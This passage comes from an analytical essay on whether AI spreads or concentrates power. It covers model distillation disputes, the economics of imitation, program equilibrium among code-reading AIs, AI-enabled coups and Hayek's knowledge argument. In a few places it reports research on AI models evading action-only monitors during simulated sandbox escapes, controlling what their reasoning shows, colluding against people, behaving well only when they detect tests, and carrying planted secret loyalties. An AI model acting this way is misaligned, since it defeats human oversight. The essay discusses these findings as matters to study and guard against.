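| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | none reported | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none reported | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

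Anthropic also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training.

Anthropic traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't examine those records, and Anthropic competes with these firms and lobbies for export controls against China. Later, on 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a further accusation against Moonshot at the end of that month. But we can't tell from the large number of requests how much the resulting models improved, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted that the disclosures did not measure distillation's role in Chinese AI.

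The three companies accused in February did not immediately reply in public, according to TechInformed. China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry was right that US companies use it. The US developer Thinking Machines trained a model partly on outputs from an earlier Kimi model, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. However, Moonshot had released that model openly, whereas Anthropic forbids such use of Claude and doesn't sell access in China. When the US government accused Moonshot in July of building K3 with Anthropic's technology, researchers objected that the government had shown no evidence, Shen (2026) reported in *AI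 experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS pointed out that outsiders have neither the Chinese developers' starting models nor their data, and that such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. DeepSeek published a small-scale comparison in its January 2025 report on R1, its first major reasoning model. Its researchers trained one version of an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and earns rewards for correct answers. That version solved 47% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while another version, trained on examples produced by R1, solved 73%.

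Distillation can therefore greatly improve a weak model. But DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning, while a company distilling Claude has to get past Anthropic's defences to extract Claude's. The student model was also much smaller than its teacher, so the result may not apply to a follower only a few months behind the leader.

Soon after the February accusations, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That much data could noticeably improve a model, since the institute's Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens at a comparable stage of training. Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial, and thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make almost no difference. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange he assumed, the 151 million exchanges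 later attributed to Alibaba would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, so he may have underestimated distillation by relying on the February figures.

His main reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning now produces many of the largest gains, and it requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which the copier must generate on its own chips. This applies regardless of the number of tokens. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), a developer's account, makes the same argument and adds that distilled examples mostly provide a better starting point. A stronger model can also help by grading the weaker model's attempts, and Anthropic reported that Z.ai had used Claude to judge its models' outputs. Lambert answered a similar suggestion in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, saying that such grading is unreliable and that using the strongest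 models for it would cost too much.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitation also tends to work less well on long tasks. A model trained to imitate another sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, because the model it copies seldom makes them. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it will finish about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks.

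Kimi K3 partly fits this account. It scored close to the best US models on popular benchmarks, but an independent British test found its hacking skills far behind, which The Decoder suggested might be a sign of distillation. Moonshot may equally have spent its limited compute on more marketable skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, shows no such gap. In September Anthropic warned that the model rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry. Mythos is closed to the general public, and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil it, though it reported that Z.ai had targeted the hacking skills of another US developer's best model. So restricting access to Mythos did not stop a rival from reaching similar skills by another route.

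### What a copy is worth on its own

Kimi K3 is free to download, but few people can run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. All of them have to be in fast memory, although only about 104 billion help to produce any one token. AMD ran the model on eight of its large AI chips. Dugan, who writes for the cloud company DigitalOcean, put the rent for the cheapest suitable set of eight at about $27,800 a month, regardless of use. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, so renting the chips only becomes cheaper than paying Moonshot at about 1.8 billion tokens a month, roughly the output of 40 heavy users. A university or a medium-sized firm could afford this, but most individuals will have to buy access from someone with a data centre.

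In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why firms that invent things so often lose the market to others. He argued that when imitation is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the factories, sales networks, service staff and other things a firm needs to bring the invention to market. For example, the British company EMI developed the CT scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and maintenance, which EMI was poorly placed to provide but competitors such as General Electric could. Within eight years EMI had left the business.

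A firm that copied a leading model would still lack the leader's customers, data centres and staff. Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on tests by Cloutier and colleagues, but they preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software built around it. They put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. Gordon (2026) reported that revenue at Moonshot, Kimi's developer, exceeded $200 million. Lambert argued in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that customers also help a developer improve its next model, because the developer can see from their everyday work which tasks the model needs to learn.

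A rival that copies a model still doesn't have the developer's next one. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently released a new model every 51 days on average, so a copy soon falls behind. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Someone other than the developer or the copier may own the complementary assets, such as data centres. DigitalOcean sells access to Kimi K3 at the same price as Moonshot does, and CNAS noted that the largest US cloud companies offer Chinese open-weight models alongside American ones. When a developer gives its weights away, some of the profit it might have earned can go to data centre owners. More firms would then have a good model, but the income from running it might go to only a few of them.

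Teece's argument concerns profit. A criminal group that wants a model for breaking into computers needs no customers or service staff, and it can rent eight suitable chips for about $38 an hour. A government that wants a model for surveillance already has an administration to use it. For such purposes, having a copy of the model may provide much of the power.

### Imitation in other industries

If easy imitation spreads power among firms, we should see it in other industries. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. The cost varied widely, and in about half the cases it was either below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's. Patents raised the cost of imitation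 by a median of only 11%, and rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

Mansfield and colleagues also found that industries tended to be less concentrated where imitation was cheap. This supports the view that copying by rivals spreads power, but the sample covered few industries. The causation could also run the other way, because an industry with many competent firms has more potential imitators, who may learn to imitate cheaply.

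In *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities* (1995), Udo Zander and Bruce Kogut studied which kinds of knowledge spread fastest. They asked engineers who knew the history of a few dozen major Swedish innovations to rate how far the manufacturing knowledge could be written down, how easily it could be taught, and how complex it was. The researchers then compared these ratings with how soon the firm transferred the knowledge to other plants and how soon competitors imitated the product.

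Firms moved knowledge between their own plants sooner when they could write it down and teach it, but this did not have the same effect on how soon competitors imitated them. Competitors imitated sooner when knowledge of the manufacturing process was already common among them, and later when the innovator kept improving its product or process.

A model's weights are about as thoroughly written down as knowledge can be. If the Swedish result carries over to AI, that fact helps us predict how fast an owner can put a capability to work in its own data centres more than how fast rivals will catch up. To predict copying by rivals, we would need to know how many developers already understand how to build frontier models and how quickly the leader improves its own.

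The Swedish findings apply better to re-creating a model than to stealing or releasing its weights. A competitor that steals a factory manual still has to build a factory and train its workers, but one that steals weights can have a working model as soon as it finds the hardware, even if nobody there understands how to train one.

### Will developers keep releasing and investing?

If imitation is cheap enough, each developer may prefer to let someone else pay to go first. Cloutier and colleagues described a fear among investors that capable open-weight models will turn AI models into a commodity and destroy the leaders' profit margins.

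Developers can protect themselves by releasing less. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that very few businesses have a financial reason to build open models, and that releasing the weights would be "business suicide" for a company that sells access to its models. Mark Zuckerberg, a longtime advocate of open release, wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026.

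Some developers nevertheless gain by giving weights away. Nvidia releases models because people who build on them buy its chips. OpenAI, which sells access to its best models, released two smaller open-weight ones in August 2025. Luong (2026) argued in *Two Loops* that open release helps Chinese developers by bringing in users whose work improves the models and attracts more users. By March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, according to Gordon. Two months later it released Kimi K3 under a licence that lets most people use the model freely but limits how far large companies can profit from it.

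Leaders that keep their weights private can also compete with imitators on price. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) analyses a market in which a small firm distils a large firm's model and undercuts it. Under some conditions, the large firm's response can drive the imitator out. The large firm can also discourage distillation by threatening to distil its own model into a cheaper version.

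So far, the threat of imitation seems to have limited what developers release more than what they invest. Anthropic's revenue grew to tens of billions of dollars while, by its own account, rivals were distilling its models on a huge scale. If distillation became much more effective, a leader might stop selling its best model and use it only for its own research, as in Hoffman's case of a developer that profits most by keeping its advances to itself. Rivals would then be unable to train on that model's outputs, and customers would have to use an older model.

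## Whom does a legible AI empower?

The effect of legibility on power depends on who can read the AI. Developers who hide their models' reasoning to make the models harder to distill also hide it from customers and regulators, but they can still read it themselves and study the models' internal activity. AIs that can read one another might make agreements that people can't. An owner who can check an AI's loyalty can give it jobs that used to require trusted people, but an outsider with the same ability might expose a plot by the owner.

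### How well can anyone read a model?

For now, even the owners of AI models can't interpret them well. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic explained that the company's interpretability team, which studies models' inner workings, was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

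Overseers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

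Both organisations have unusually good access to models, yet most arguments about legible AI depend on someone being able to read models far better than either can. These arguments are best treated as forecasts of what would happen if people could read models better. It may matter a great deal who first gets the tools to do so.

### AIs that read each other

Suppose two AIs, A and B, must each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

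| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A and B each gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both defect and get nothing, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players can cooperate without a court to enforce their agreement and without expecting to meet again.

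This solution is stable, but an extra space in one of the programs makes both defect. Two firms that wrote their own software would therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, compared a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to anticipate each of them.

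Tennenholtz also proved that programs that read each other can make a very unequal outcome as stable as an equal one. An outcome can be stable if it gives each player at least what that player could secure when the others do their worst, which in this game is 0. Suppose the shared program makes B always cooperate but A cooperate only 40% of the time. On average A gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, and B gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. B still has no reason to switch, because any other program would get it at most 0.

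LaVictoire and colleagues looked for programs that could cooperate without having identical code. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though what each can prove about the other depends on what the other can prove about it. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.

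Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both FairBots then find the proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. A FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its formal system proves only true statements.

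FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. The paper's PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBots cooperate with FairBots and with each other, but exploit programs that cooperate unconditionally. Agents like these would be peaceful among themselves but give nothing to anyone who cooperates with them regardless of how they act.

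Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. A suspicious program defects unless it finds proof that the other program will cooperate. A trusting program cooperates unless it finds proof that the other will defect. If the length limit is high enough, two suspicious programs cooperate with each other and two trusting ones defect. In both cases the prediction is self-fulfilling, so a version of Löb's theorem guarantees that the programs can prove it. When Critch and colleagues asked audiences totalling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two suspicious programs would do, about 95% answered incorrectly.

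A program that rewards only cooperation it can verify will defect against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse. People and most human institutions can't be verified this way either, because they have no source code to show. If AIs came to deal with one another in this way, anyone they couldn't verify might get worse terms, however trustworthy they were.

### From short programs to real models

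Language models can already read short programs written by other models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% of the time when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that acted partly at random.

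Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, write programs to play against each other. Before writing each new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. But in a simulation of evolution in the prisoner's dilemma, a population of deceivers was stable, as was a population of cooperators. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round, and later relied more on the history of play. Since the agents played each other repeatedly, we can't tell how much of their cooperation came from reading code.

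*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. But an AI's dealings with other AIs depend on its network, and a network with trillions of parameters is far harder to interpret than a short Python program. A more realistic question for the near future is what AIs would do if they could partially read each other.

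*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) investigated this with eight simple programs. Each program received a noisy signal of its opponent's identity, and transparency was defined as the fraction of uncertainty that the signal removed. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence, mutual defection was the only stable outcome at 47% transparency. At 48%, full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. Cooperation needed only 14% transparency when programs required 50% confidence, and 100% when they required certainty.

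These thresholds depend on the eight programs, on how the researchers blurred the signals, and on an unproven assumption about a few outcomes. But if real AIs behave similarly, a small improvement in how well they read each other could suddenly make large-scale cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a danger because the AIs might collude against people. An owner who uses one AI to monitor another has reason to keep them from reading each other too well.

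Duclaux and colleagues also proved that letting players read each other's programs doesn't change the game's stable outcomes if each player can swap its program for another that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then still defect. An AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test gets the same advantage without swapping programs, so it is risky to rely only on testing an AI's behaviour.

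### Merge or make peace?

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AIs might go beyond cooperating and merge. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the new company must manage employees who have their own aims. Two AIs could avoid that too by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transferring everything they own to it.

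If U₁ and U₂ are the two AIs' utility functions, the new AI would maximise

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight each AI's goals receive. The original AIs would have to verify the new one only once, while building it. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might merge step by step into a singleton, without anyone conquering anyone else.

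Minds that can't merge might instead rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, with a trusted third party checking that they all had. Dai noted that this process might stop at two blocs, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

One objection is that today's models have no explicit utility function to average. Whatever guides their choices may be spread throughout the network and entangled with their other abilities. Defenders of the merging argument reply that AIs with separable goals could merge and would therefore outcompete the rest. But this holds only if such AIs are possible and nearly as capable as the others, and Hanson's doubts about separable values apply here too.

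Bargaining would also remain hard. Suppose two AIs each control 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 60 units and each side would have an even chance of winning the remaining 140, so each expects 70 from fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful division between 70–130 and 130–70 to war, but they would still have to agree on one, and each side has reason to exaggerate its strength.

A merged AI that gives equal weight to two AIs' goals can still spend everything on one of them. Suppose the two AIs have 200 units of resources between them. The first can turn each unit into 1 unit of what it values, and the second can turn each unit into 1.1 units of what it values. If neither goal has diminishing returns, the merged AI will spend all 200 units on the second AI's goal. The first AI would do better to fight than to merge on these terms. It might accept a guaranteed share or a lottery instead,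 but the two would still have to agree on the size of the share or the odds.

An AI could also show its rival code that it doesn't actually run. In Tennenholtz's game, a common computer runs the programs that the players submit, so the code they read is the code that acts. Rival AIs would need some equivalent. Building a new AI together helps, since both sides can watch, but an AI could hand over its known assets and keep a hidden copy of itself. Showing real code is risky too, because a rival that can read all of a model's weights can usually copy them. Making a credible promise might therefore mean letting the rival copy the model.

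Finally, AIs may only gradually get better at coordinating. Blocs of AIs would then grow over years, and people might notice the danger and respond before any bloc became too strong to stop. People might also hand over important decisions while AIs were only somewhat better at coordinating than humans, when AIs would still do better by following the law than by fighting. Gradual improvement could still end in a singleton, but people would have more time to prevent one.

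Dai's case for merging relies on new AIs being easier to verify than existing ones. If existing AIs could reliably read one another, they could enforce promises while keeping their separate goals. Trade would become easier, and merging would lose much of its advantage. They would also have fewer reasons to fight, since wars often begin because each side misjudges the other's strength or doubts that the other will keep its word. This legibility could therefore favour a stable peace among many powers, whereas a single bloc is more likely if only purpose-built AIs can be verified.

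In both cases the parties to the agreement are AIs. If they avoid conflict by reading each other's code, they will have less need for the courts and contracts that also protect people.

### Rulers who need no followers

The hardliners' coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. Anyone who takes power by force depends on many people who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence by giving institutional leaders a workforce of AIs loyal only to them.

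*AI-enabled coups* considers AIs that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought, which published the work, warns in a summary that coups could occur even in established democracies, and that the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. According to the paper, strikes and civil disobedience might no longer work, because a new ruler could use AIs to replace the strikers and even the supporters who had helped with the coup.

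A cautious ruler would want evidence that AIs are loyal before giving them control of an army. Vaid's experiments suggest that testing a single copy may not provide this evidence, but better tools for reading models could. An AI that nobody can read is risky to use in a coup because it might obey someone else or nobody at all. Research that makes models legible to their owners could therefore remove one of the remaining reasons for a would-be dictator to rely on people.

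A plotter could also give an AI a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing a small group's interests. Davidson and colleagues compared such an AI to a human spy. Spies have to be recruited individually, but an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Government officials or foreign adversaries might insert a secret loyalty, but Davidson and colleagues thought the leaders of AI projects posed the greatest risk.

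Legibility to outsiders makes this kind of plot harder. Davidson and colleagues recommended that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties. The auditors would have to be independent of a project's leaders, because the leaders are the main suspects. A security service has to vet human officers one at a time, but auditors who found a secret loyalty in one model would have found it in every copy. They would still have to confirm that the model in use was the one they had examined, because the owner could show them a version without the loyalty.

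Today's tools for reading AI systems probably favour someone who plants a secret loyalty over an auditor trying to find it. The planter already knows what the loyalty is, whereas the auditor has to search an enormous network without knowing what form it takes. Poor legibility hinders a ruler who depends on an AI built by others, but it may help a developer who builds a disloyal AI for that ruler. Better tools would help the public most if auditors got them at least as soon as owners did.

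Davidson and colleagues also proposed measures that don't depend on reading models. AI projects could share their frontier systems with several stakeholders, so that no small group had exclusive use of them. Governments could buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for one compromised supplier to control everything.

### Inspectors and treaties

States could also use legible AI to check one another's promises. When two states agree not to let AIs launch weapons, or not to train models for certain kinds of attack, each is more likely to comply if it can see that the other is complying. Verification can therefore help several powers coexist, but it can also support a singleton created by treaty.

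Good inspections reveal little beyond whether a state is keeping its promise. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, US inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. They could check for banned missiles without learning how the factories made the permitted ones.

AI makes this harder. An inspector with full access to a model's weights could copy the model or look for inputs that deceive it, so a state may refuse the access that would make its promise credible. Shulman's idea of resetting emulated inspectors would help only if both states trusted the reset. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the state wasn't running a second model somewhere else, which they couldn't learn from the declared model even if they could read it perfectly.

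Critch and colleagues suggested how inspections might lead two institutions to cooperate without a common enforcer. Representatives of each institution would examine the other's policies, culture and staff. If each institution was ready to cooperate once it knew the other would, both would sign a statement predicting that they would cooperate. The statement would be a self-fulfilling prediction, like the proof that two FairBots find, rather than a contract.

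Critch and colleagues also warned that inspections can destroy cooperation. Two institutions may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal. Like a pair of trusting programs, they may both defect once they can see inside each other. Critch and colleagues therefore advised institutions to change their policies before revealing their inner workings, so that they cooperate because of evidence of goodwill instead of ignorance. Duclaux and colleagues later proved that, in the formal system they used, a trusting program that meets a suspicious one cooperates and gets exploited. An institution that opened up with the wrong policy could therefore lose even if it meant well.

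### When AI reads what people know

AI can also make people's knowledge legible to their employers. This matters because one of the best-known arguments against concentrating economic power is that no centre can know enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the ground that much useful knowledge exists only in the minds of people on the spot. A shipper might know that a lorry is about to travel half empty. By the time a planning board had gathered and processed millions of such facts, they would be out of date, and people can't put some of what they know into words. Hayek concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions.

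Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the situation even if Hayek was right. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) modelled how in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. In their model, a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés, each put effort into the business, for instance by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so they bargain over the proceeds afterwards. A manager who owns her café can fall back on it if the bargaining fails, so she can expect a larger share and has more reason to make the effort.

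Let v be the value that a manager's extra effort adds when she and headquarters run her café together. If headquarters owns both cafés and coordinates them, the same effort adds λv, where λ is at least 1. If she leaves and runs her own café alone, it adds αv, where α is between 0 and 1. The model assumes that each party receives its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join the business. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's incentive to make the effort is

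λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and
v/6 + αv/2 if the managers own them.

The first expression is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Central ownership is then better overall, because headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. If a manager could achieve alone a fifth of what she achieves with headquarters, α is 0.2, and the condition holds when coordination raises the value of her effort by more than 60%.

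Hayek's argument applies when the managers can't pass on their knowledge. Even if headquarters owns the second café, it can't use it without the second manager's knowledge, so it has nothing to coordinate when it deals with the first manager alone. The first manager's incentive under central ownership therefore falls from λv/6 to v/6. If she could achieve anything alone, this is less than her incentive under local ownership, v/6 + αv/2. Headquarters has the same incentive either way, so local ownership is better, however large the gains from coordination would have been.

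AI changes this result by turning local knowledge into databases and model weights, which headquarters can own along with the cafés. The coordination gain returns, and central ownership is again better if λ is large enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also modelled Hayek's other worry, that no single mind could process so much information. If headquarters can handle only K of N cafés, central ownership is better when

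λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés, α at 0.2 and a headquarters that can handle 25 of them, central ownership is better if λ exceeds about 4.8. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, central ownership is better if λ exceeds about 1.2. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may be better even when λ is lower.

Some of Hayek's case survives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have an advantage in physical skills, in reading faces and voices, and in rare situations with little data, though they expect these advantages to shrink as AI improves. They also note that a distant controller may react too slowly in combat or on Mars, and that laws or public preferences may keep people in charge. Central ownership faces a harder problem in their model, because a manager who owns nothing has less reason to learn about her neighbourhood. Headquarters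 may acquire what she already knows but get less new knowledge from her. Whether this matters depends on how much AI can find out without her.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that codifying knowledge can also make headquarters' expertise transferable to local managers, which may make decentralisation feasible where it wasn't before. A café owner with a good model might then manage without a franchise. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect centralisation to prevail where coordination matters most. The Swedish evidence on imitation supports them to some extent, since codifying knowledge helped the firms that owned it more than it helped their competitors.

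The early evidence offered for the model comes mainly from older information technology. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to give away samples. US retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Over roughly the same period, the combined market share of the four largest retail firms rose from under 15% to more than 40%. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger. These trends fit the model, but cheap imports and the spread of large out-of-town stores may explain part of them.

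The model compares ways of organising one business, so it doesn't predict how many businesses will survive. If ten retail chains replaced ten thousand family shops, far fewer people would decide what to stock and what to charge. But the ten chains could still compete with one another, unlike the shops under Hayek's central planning board.

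## Does a modular design spread power?

A firm that can build one part of an AI system and buy or borrow the rest needs far less money and skill than a firm that builds everything. Modular design could therefore let many more firms compete. It could also concentrate power if everyone depends on a part that only one firm can supply. Which happens depends on whether parts from different makers work together and how easily users can replace each part.

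### Can AIs trade what they have learned?

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They mainly debated whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it far outpaced the rest of the world, which depended partly on whether its improvements would spread to other AIs.

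Yudkowsky thought AIs would not trade what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept. Their thoughts are then in effect written in different languages, even if both run the same source code. Sharing would be harder still between AIs with different designs. Programmers in 2008 could get databases of chess games, but they could not buy ready-made learned content and plug it into a new program. Yudkowsky expected the same barrier to stop AIs from trading improvements to their code, so each project's gains would stay with that project and compound there. He made an exception for AIs deliberately built to share content.

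Hanson replied that most technologies begin with many incompatible designs, such as steam-powered cars, and then converge on a few that work. Researchers with grand theories have little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies selling software have good reason to. He also listed things that narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Rivals can copy leaked information, shared standards make the leaks easier to use, suppliers profit when one of their customers wins, and network effects can lead users to prefer a product because others use it, whatever its quality.

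A 2023 review of their predictions, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, judged Hanson the clear winner on sharing. AI developers have converged on neural networks, mostly of one type, the transformer, so an improvement to transformers can help with speech, images and text. Programmers routinely build what one network has learned into another system. They can also average the weights of two image generators adapted from the same original and get a sensible blend. But Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import. The review also noted that so far people, rather than the AIs themselves, exchange learned content between AIs.

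Distillation is further evidence for Hanson, because it works even when the two networks have different designs. But Yudkowsky's apple example still has some force, because averaging weights usually works only for models with a common ancestor. Two networks trained separately from scratch tend to arrange what they learn differently, even with the same architecture.

Standardisation has not given developers equal access to AI. Anyone can read how a transformer works, but the leading developers keep their best weights and much of their data private. Some standards also belong to one company. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, was written in CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its own chips. CUDA became common across the field, which helped researchers share code but also gave them a reason to keep buying from Nvidia.

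Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs freely traded improvements, people could not install them in their own brains. He compared humans in such an economy to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. People can still benefit by owning or using AIs, but sharing improvements could narrow the gaps between AI developers without narrowing the gap between AIs and people.

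### Many services, or one model with many uses?

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) took modularity further by arguing that general ability need not belong to any single AI. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, each system in a growing collection performs a bounded task. A translation service might contain a great deal of knowledge about history and chemistry, but its task would end once it had translated the text. Other services would combine and coordinate the simpler ones.

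Drexler's model also covers AI research, which consists of tasks such as proposing designs, building systems and testing them. As developers automate more of these tasks, AI technology improves faster, without any one system having to rewrite itself. Clients could choose between services and have one check another's work.

Drexler also gave a reason to expect central control over development. The developer of a self-driving car can pool data from all its cars, which may drive millions of miles a day. A small competitor learns from far fewer miles. Customers may therefore see many separate services, while the firms with the most customers get the best data for improving them.

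Dai objected that many of these services might be natural monopolies, meaning that one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several can. Suppose a service costs 100 to develop and 1 for each customer. With 100 customers, a single supplier's average cost is 2. If two suppliers each develop the service and split the customers equally, their average cost is 3. The single supplier's advantage is smaller if most of the cost comes from running the service, and competitors may still survive if customers want different things.

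Dai thought the danger was greatest for a basic service that many others rely on. Anyone who could alter it might corrupt every service built on it, and so redirect a large share of the world's thinking to their own ends. The controllers of several basic services might have this opportunity at once. A reader doubted that this situation could last, because control of the world is such a large prize that somebody would gamble on seizing it before a rival did. Dai answered that the services would not be agents with their own ambitions, and that their human owners might be too cautious to try.

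He also imagined a company that sold coordination. Any firm that hired the company's AI as its chief executive would cooperate efficiently with every other firm that had done the same. Each new customer would make the service more valuable to the next, so the same AI could end up running most of the separate firms in a market.

The AI industry has so far produced fewer narrow specialists than a reader of Drexler might have expected. One frontier model can translate, write programs and draft contracts. Yudkowsky predicted something like this in 2008. He thought an AI that could do biology research as well as a person, but nothing else, was about as likely as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. Drexler's account allows for general models, because he defined services by what they do, not how they work. But if one model can provide hundreds of services, we can infer little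 about the number of suppliers from the number of services.

### Networks of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) revived the idea for AI agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argued that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents that each lack it, which they called "patchwork AGI". For example, an agent asked for a financial report might send one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse the trends, and then combine their results.

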